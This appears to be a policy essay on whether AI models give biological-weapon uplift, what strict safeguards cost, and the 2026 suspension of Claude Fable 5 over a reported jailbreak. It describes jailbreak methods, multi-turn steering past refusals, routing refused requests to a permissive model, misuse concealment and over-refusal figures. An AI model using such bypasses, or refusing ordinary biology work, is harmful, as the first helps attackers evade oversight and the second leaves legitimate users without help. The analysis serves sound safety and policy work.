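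The participants' records help explain why the models did not help more. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for a task involving DNA. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The AI group found the models less helpful in week eight than in week two, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

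According to the records, the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, or nearly 900 over the whole trial. That is within Greenblatt's guess of hundreds or thousands, and far above the 100 he used to calculate the odds that his monitoring plan would catch an attacker. A novice who depends on a model for practical work seems to need it constantly, so monitors should get many chances to notice an attacker, unless the attacker has a jailbreak they always miss.

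### Better results on paper

Trials that ask people to answer questions or write plans have had more mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and took several written tests over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one longer task. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also tried.

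Earlier planning trials found little uplift. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks related to biological threats. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The policy institute RAND also found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans that year, though some of its participants ran into refusals, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards. By 2026, Anthropic's own trial with biologists had found clear uplift. Participants using its models averaged 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was good enough to work as written.

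| Type of trial | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, 2025 models | 153 novices | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Computer-based biology problems | 57 novices | About four times as accurate with AI |
| Written plans, GPT-4 (trial published in 2024) | Experts and students | No significant difference |
| Written plans, 2026 models | Biologists with doctorates | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

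The two trials of written plans used different tasks and scoring as well as models of different ages, so comparing them doesn't show how fast uplift is growing, though better models very likely account for some of the change. The difference between the two novice trials is easier to explain. A novice can pass on a model's answer to a written question without understanding it, and in the computer-based trial the novices did worse than the models alone. In a laboratory, the novice has to recognize a bad answer and do the work by hand.

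These trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and no public trial of the same size has tested the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Using it to argue that today's models are harmless in novices' hands also assumes that more than a year of rapid progress made little difference to how much models help with laboratory work.

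### Why information may not be the main obstacle

The laboratory trial fits a long-standing objection to fears about AI and weapons, which is that would-be attackers lack other things, such as manual skill, more than they lack information. A protocol may tell someone to handle cells gently, but they learn what gentle means by ruining some cells or watching someone else. This is presumably why the participants found videos so useful.

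Attackers also need materials and somewhere to work. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to obtain either. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project. A real attacker would have to do all of this without attracting attention, so even the few people who finished the core sequence were far from being able to make a weapon.

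Large programs need organization as well. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A chatbot can't replace an institution of that size, but a small group trying to copy a known weapon may not need such an institution.

Perhaps the skeptics' strongest point is that few people want to cause mass death. As a hypothetical example of how this affects the risk, suppose 20 groups try to make a biological weapon over ten years and each has a 1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the expected number rises to 0.28, or to 0.52 if the multiplier is 2.62, the upper end of the trial's range. If twice as many groups also try because AI makes the task look easier, these figures double to 0.56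 and 1.05.

These increases are far from letting anyone make a plague on request, but they matter because a single success could do great harm. The trial measured how well people did after they had agreed to take part, so we can't learn from it whether AI makes more people try to build weapons.

There is also a good case for watching people with some training rather than novices. They can ask better questions, spot a model's errors and carry out the work, so models should make them dangerous first. The expert ratings and planning trials support this, but nobody has published a controlled trial of experts doing the laboratory work. The low-stakes period may therefore end at different times for different attackers. Anthropic's statement about an unguarded Mythos 5 suggests that it ended by the middle of 2026 for skilled groups with their own laboratories, but there is no comparable evidence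 that it has ended for novices.

The obstacles can also shrink. Hong and colleagues mention tools that automate laboratory work, which would reduce the need for practical skill, and expect people to get better at using models. Someone who fails after eight weeks may succeed after a year, especially if AI helps them get past the early steps.

### What the misuse cases show

Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with the near future, the result can't show whether AI already provides uplift. The experts' main concern was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled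 attackers, an effect that was hard to detect in the laboratory trial.

Evidence from actual use mostly concerns people who are already skilled. The five cases Anthropic published in September 2026, which showed the limits of account bans and filters, all involved working scientists. Their intentions are unclear, since research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. The company's head of threat intelligence told The New York Times that it was "an incredibly nuanced situation," as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

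Some details suggest concealment. The blocked grant application described the project as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Later documents from the same project emphasized how the researchers had weakened the virus, although the original aim was to enhance it. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. But scientists hide details from competitors and officials for many reasons, and those in a secret program may not know its purpose, as most at Biopreparat did not.

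Anthropic says one researcher who spent weeks planning work on a dangerous virus probably had physical access to samples. Such a person already has the skills and materials that novices lack, so a shortage of time or ideas is more likely to hold the work back. Claude helped most with these, drafting a grant application for one user and helping others analyze data or design experiments. It is hard to say how much this sped up the research because there was no comparison group.

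None of the five cases involved a known attack or a finished weapon. Anthropic presents them as evidence of serious research by state-linked institutions that regularly evade its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude." This claim is narrower than headlines about weapons research suggest. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells the access programs it recommends, but it also published cases in which its own safeguards had let most of the work through.

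The news article *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025. Biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate".

People ask about poisons because they are writing a crime novel or worrying about a pet, and a few ask because they want to hurt someone. The number of questions is a poor measure of how many people intend harm. An accurate answer is a failure of the safeguards if the developer meant to block it, but it provides uplift only if the person could not easily have found the information elsewhere. Most poisonings threaten one person or a few, so even a successful one would usually fall far short of the mass harm that defines the end of the low-stakes period.

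The same article describes tests by the technology company Cisco, whose researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The highest success rate was 88 percent. The tests are further evidence that an attacker can gradually steer a conversation past a model's refusals. However, the success rate measures how often a model answered, not whether the answer would help anyone, so it is not evidence about uplift.

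### An attacker can choose the weakest safeguards

Even if one company's defenses were perfect, attackers could still use other models. In the first of Anthropic's cases, the platform's operator added an automatic test before each release. The test sent requests that Claude normally refuses and failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. The operator had asked Claude to write much of the code, describing the task as fixing over-refusal.

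The danger therefore depends on the most capable model that an attacker can use without effective safeguards. One company's defenses reduce it only by the difference between its own model and the attacker's next choice:

benefit of the defense = uplift from the guarded model − uplift from the best unguarded alternative.

If the alternative is just as good, the benefit is zero, though monitoring may still reveal who tried.

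Suppose, with made-up scores, that company A's model would give an attacker 100 units of help, company B's 90, and the best open-weight model 70. If only A has strong defenses, the attacker switches to B and loses 10 units. If B then builds strong defenses, the attacker switches to the open-weight model and loses another 20. A's defenses achieve little alone, but without them B's would achieve nothing, because the attacker would keep using A. This is why it matters that Grok and Gemini did so much worse than Claude and GPT-5.6 on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

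Danger may not rise steadily with each unit of help. If a weapon project needs at least 95 units, A's defenses alone prevent it. If it needs 60, the open-weight model provides enough help, so neither company's defenses prevent it. Nobody knows how many units a given attacker needs, though a trained biologist probably needs fewer than a student.

Anthropic's case of the researcher confined to its weakest models is a real example of such a loss. The company estimated that those models helped the researcher much less than its stronger ones would have. But the researcher could have switched to another company's model, which would have reduced the benefit of the restriction.

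Open-weight models limit how much protection closed companies can provide, even together, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is less than a year, people can already download models more capable than those in the laboratory trial, which ended in August 2025. In that case, the results of the trial's AI group, which used leading models without classifiers, provide a rough and probably low estimate of how much help a novice can now get without breaking any company's defenses.

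The same reasoning suggests that serious uplift for more skilled attackers was possible by June 2026, when Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

| Lag between closed and open-weight models | When an open-weight model would match Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| 6 months | December 2026 |
| 9 months | March 2027 |
| 12 months | June 2027 |

These dates assume that the lag in biology is the same as the lag in general ability. It could be longer if open-weight developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data, or shorter if they copy more from closed models. Since February 2026, Anthropic has disrupted attempts by seven Chinese laboratories at what it calls illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers on a huge scale and training their own model on them. Anthropic saw no attempts against its restricted Mythos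 5.

Early defenses also limit what other models can learn through distillation, a benefit the simple formula leaves out. A distilled model is trained on its teacher's answers, so if the teacher refused the most dangerous questions, the training data won't include answers to them. This protection is only partial, because the distilled model may still become better at reasoning and apply that to biology it learned elsewhere.

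The closed companies' defenses therefore mainly provide the time to prepare that Davies described, and only for as long as the lag lasts. Nine months could be valuable if governments use it to tighten checks on orders of genetic material or prepare for outbreaks, since those measures work whichever model an attacker uses. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the defenses still keep the newest models from attackers, but each level of ability becomes available without safeguards about nine months after the closed companies reach it.

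## What strict defenses cost, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Strict defenses mostly burden people who have no interest in weapons, such as scientists, doctors, programmers and businesses. This burden is easier to justify for a model that could help someone make a weapon than for one that couldn't, so the case for acting early depends partly on how large it is.

### Blocked biology questions

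When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A small anonymous test on seconds0.pages.dev suggests that the first filter was crude. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

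In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of blocked biology questions by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or study for an exam. But Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

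SecureBio measures over-refusal independently. For its benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 biology prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users, but answer 149 of those for verified researchers. It should answer the other 144 for anyone. The benchmark includes both kinds because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first kind.

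SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how two models' scores changed within weeks.

| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97–99% |

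Some of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so Opus 5.5 probably refuses a much smaller share of everyday biology questions. After a week, it answered many more of these prompts, while its refusal rate on hazardous ones barely changed. This suggests that much of the earlier over-refusal did little to stop direct requests. The over-refusal may have helped against jailbreaks, which the benchmark doesn't test, because a filter with a wide safety margin is harder to evade.

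Scientists who are refused can also switch to another model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. Opus 5.5 refused, but open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist rated the best two answers at 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for the older Opus 5. One of those two answers cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. This was only one question with one judge, but it shows that a refusal achieves little when a good open-weight model is available, because a scientist can switch models in a few minutes and an attacker can do so just as easily.

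Vetting customers reduces over-refusal for those who qualify. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programs for life scientists and security teams. A student or a small charity may find it harder to qualify, so the burden of strict filters falls increasingly on people without an institution behind them.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that 10 of every million requests are dangerous. A filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest:

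dangerous requests blocked = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

harmless requests blocked = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The filter therefore blocks about 105 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and the chance that a blocked request is dangerous is 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5, or about 0.9 percent.

Making the filter stricter quickly increases the number of harmless requests it blocks. If the developer raises the share of dangerous requests it catches to 99 percent, and the share of harmless requests it blocks rises to 1 percent as a result, the filter stops 9.9 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is 0.4 more dangerous requests and 9,000 more harmless ones than before, or 22,500 more wrong blocks for each additional dangerous request stopped.

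The average also doesn't show which users get blocked. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests are about biology and that all 1,000 wrong blocks fall on them. The filter then blocks a tenth of biology questions, and a biologist who asks 20 a day has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of being blocked at least once on any given day. Biologists could find the product unusable even though the company truthfully reports a refusal rate of 0.1 percent.

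The filter may still be worth having. If each wrong block wastes $2 of someone's time, the original filter costs users $2,000 per million requests, or about $210 for each dangerous request it stops. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage, the filter pays for itself if at least one in about five million of those dangerous requests would have led to an attack. But if the model can't provide uplift, stopping them prevents no attacks, and the only benefit for the $2,000 is that the developer gets practice.

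### Computing, privacy and staff

Extra computing is now probably the smallest of these drawbacks, since Anthropic has cut the overhead of its classifiers from about 24 percent to about 1 percent.

Privacy has been harder to protect. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a monitor that doesn't retain past conversations will miss it. Many customers understood this reasoning but found the rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

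Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems look for misuse over time and send any warnings to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is testing a different system that looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

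Anthropic's arrangement should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to know about the theft. It is much weaker when the customer misuses the model, as with the platform operator who kept returning under new identities. Anthropic also promised eligible customers that it would keep none of their data until the new system was ready. By Anthropic's own reasoning, this makes misuse harder to detect in the meantime.

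The hardest drawback to measure is the research that work on defenses displaces. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. We don't know what they would have done otherwise. O'Gara suggests that jailbreak defense take up no more than 5 to 10 percent of safety-focused researchers' work, but this is a judgment about priorities, and nobody has measured the value of the research it would displace. A company that starts early can hire gradually instead of taking people from other projects shortly before a launch.

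### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

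On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat.

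At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

One of several reasons the administration gave was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited this risk in the letter, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law. Others doubted that the power covered a model people use over the internet, because in their view nothing is exported.

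David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is plainly serious. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that another official told Politico the controls were "a last resort".

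Other complaints were about the company's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official accusing Anthropic of "recklessness" and reports that the government had told the company the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over Anthropic giving a foreign organization access to Mythos. The White House linked the organization to the Chinese Communist Party, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without any threat of export controls.

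Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, and people close to the company deny that it refused to fix anything. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the government was acting on objective security concerns, pointing to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Both sides' accounts are hard to check because the calls were private. But if officials acted partly because they thought the company was dismissive, even passing every technical test might not have kept the model online.

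### What the jailbreak produced

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the jailbreak narrow. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

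Anthropic later tested this claim. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who designed the first bug bounty programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did fix it when asked, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris concludes that this was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She expected any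 attempt to block this work to make the model worse at defense.

Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the paper, and she believed at the time that she was the only outsider who had read it. However, *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, though many hadn't seen the paper.

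Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The government ran its own tests but has not published results that support this claim. The public evidence favors Anthropic's view that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get. The government's strongest argument is that a filter that fails on an easy request may also fail on a dangerous one, and officials didn't want to wait to find out. That concern would have justified urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason to cut off every foreign user.

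The episode is also less relevant to weapons of mass destruction than its prominence suggests, because the reported harm concerned software flaws, where attackers and defenders often need the same answers. Hardly any ordinary scientists need the most dangerous answers in biology, so a developer can be much stricter there while disrupting less legitimate work, provided it draws the boundary narrowly.

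### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and proposed changes to its safeguards. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, judged the first changes insufficient. Anthropic made further changes, and agency heads gradually gave their approval.

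The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nearly three weeks after it went offline. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also made four commitments:

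- to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- to report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the fixes;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work toward a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so they may not have been formal conditions for lifting the controls.

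Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had been right that blocking the behavior would hinder defenders, though wrong that nobody could meaningfully block it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she warns that other US companies will now feel pressure to make their filters too sensitive, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. Neither she nor Anthropic quantifies how much the change slows defenders.

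### What counts as a failed defense

R Street, a free-market think tank, criticized the government for acting without published criteria or notice, arguing that rules that look arbitrary encourage companies to game them or comply selectively. An official did tell Axios that the administration would want to review any model at Mythos's level or above, but that only describes which models need review, not how well their safeguards must work.

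At least four standards are possible, and Fable 5 does very differently under each.

| Standard | Fable 5 in June and July 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak at all | Failed | Probably no useful model can pass |
| No universal jailbreak | Passed, as far as testers knew | The result depends on how hard testers try |
| A minimum cost to the attacker | Unclear, because nobody had found a universal jailbreak to price | The cost collapses once someone shares the jailbreak |
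| A minimum set of known defenses | Passed FAR.AI's test in July | New and adaptive attacks may still work |

The government came close to applying the first standard. It is simple and in theory protects the public most, but under it a jailbreak that produces a harmless software repair counts the same as one that produces a weapon. A company can meet it only by withholding the model or making it refuse so much that few people would want it.

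Anthropic preferred the second. It works better against weapons projects, which need many answers over a long time, than against hacking, where one serious flaw in widely used software may be enough. It also gives companies a reason not to search hard for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, testers including the UK AI Security Institute had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 by June 12. But the institute had found one in every system covered by its 2025 report, so a model may pass only until a skilled team spends longer testing it.

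A standard that sets a minimum effort for finding a jailbreak fits the idea of a threat model best. A regulator could require, for example, that a universal jailbreak for biology take a skilled team at least 200 hours to find. But if the first team posts its method online, later attackers may need far less time. The standard would therefore also need to limit how long a known jailbreak keeps working.

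FAR.AI proposes the fourth standard, that developers should use defenses that are already public and that several competitors have deployed. *AI Security Leaderboard* argues that this is much easier to justify than a specific level of robustness, because it is hard to say how much is enough. A developer whose model fails has no good excuse, since better engineering would have prevented the failure. But the standard doesn't cover findings like Amazon's, where the dispute is over whether the model should have refused at all.

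Anthropic has drafted a severity scale to try to settle such disputes. Each jailbreak used for hacking gets a grade from 0 to 4. Graders add up the jailbreak's scores on four criteria, and can raise the resulting grade but not lower it. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, they give it a 0 and stop. Based on Anthropic's account of its own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get a 0.

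The scale would conveniently clear Anthropic, which published it after the dispute. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop it, and grading jailbreaks is better than treating them all alike. A government could use the grades to decide whether a jailbreak calls for a routine fix, a temporary restriction or a shutdown, as long as someone other than the developer assigns them.

The choice of standard also determines how early a developer must start. Companies could probably install known defenses within months, since others have published the methods. Nobody knows how long it would take to build defenses that withstand an expert team for 200 hours, and no starting date is early enough to prevent every jailbreak. The three-year figure in the lead-time example is of little use until developers and governments agree on what counts as a finished defense.

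### Who should judge a reported jailbreak

Amazon's finding reached the Treasury secretary before anyone had agreed on how serious it was. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Independent researchers have far fewer options than Amazon. Testing a model for harmful answers usually violates its developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the legal protections for people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover people who report jailbreaks.

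The rules also vary by subject. Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. For chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks, Anthropic must first accept the researcher into its confidential program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the political pressure that followed the Fable 5 suspension rather than to a difference in how serious the risks are.

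Another reason to treat the two differently is that a company can patch software after someone publishes an attack on it, but no patch can protect people from instructions for a weapon. That is a good argument for keeping working prompts and dangerous answers secret permanently, but it doesn't justify stopping a researcher from warning the government or another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow both kinds of warning.

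Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also found that the buttons give users no way to describe the jailbreak method and no assurance that anyone will act on the report.

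Companies may have a legal reason to avoid jailbreak reports. If a jailbreak later contributes to an attack, a record that the company knew about it could help victims prove negligence. Companies that accept reports grade them by criteria researchers can't see, and they have an incentive to grade them low because a serious jailbreak embarrasses them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Later, they want an outside organization to grade the reports, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. Developers would jointly pay the researchers. In July 2026, academics from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool. It sends reports about AI systems to the existing coordination center for software flaws, but developers can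 still choose whether to respond.
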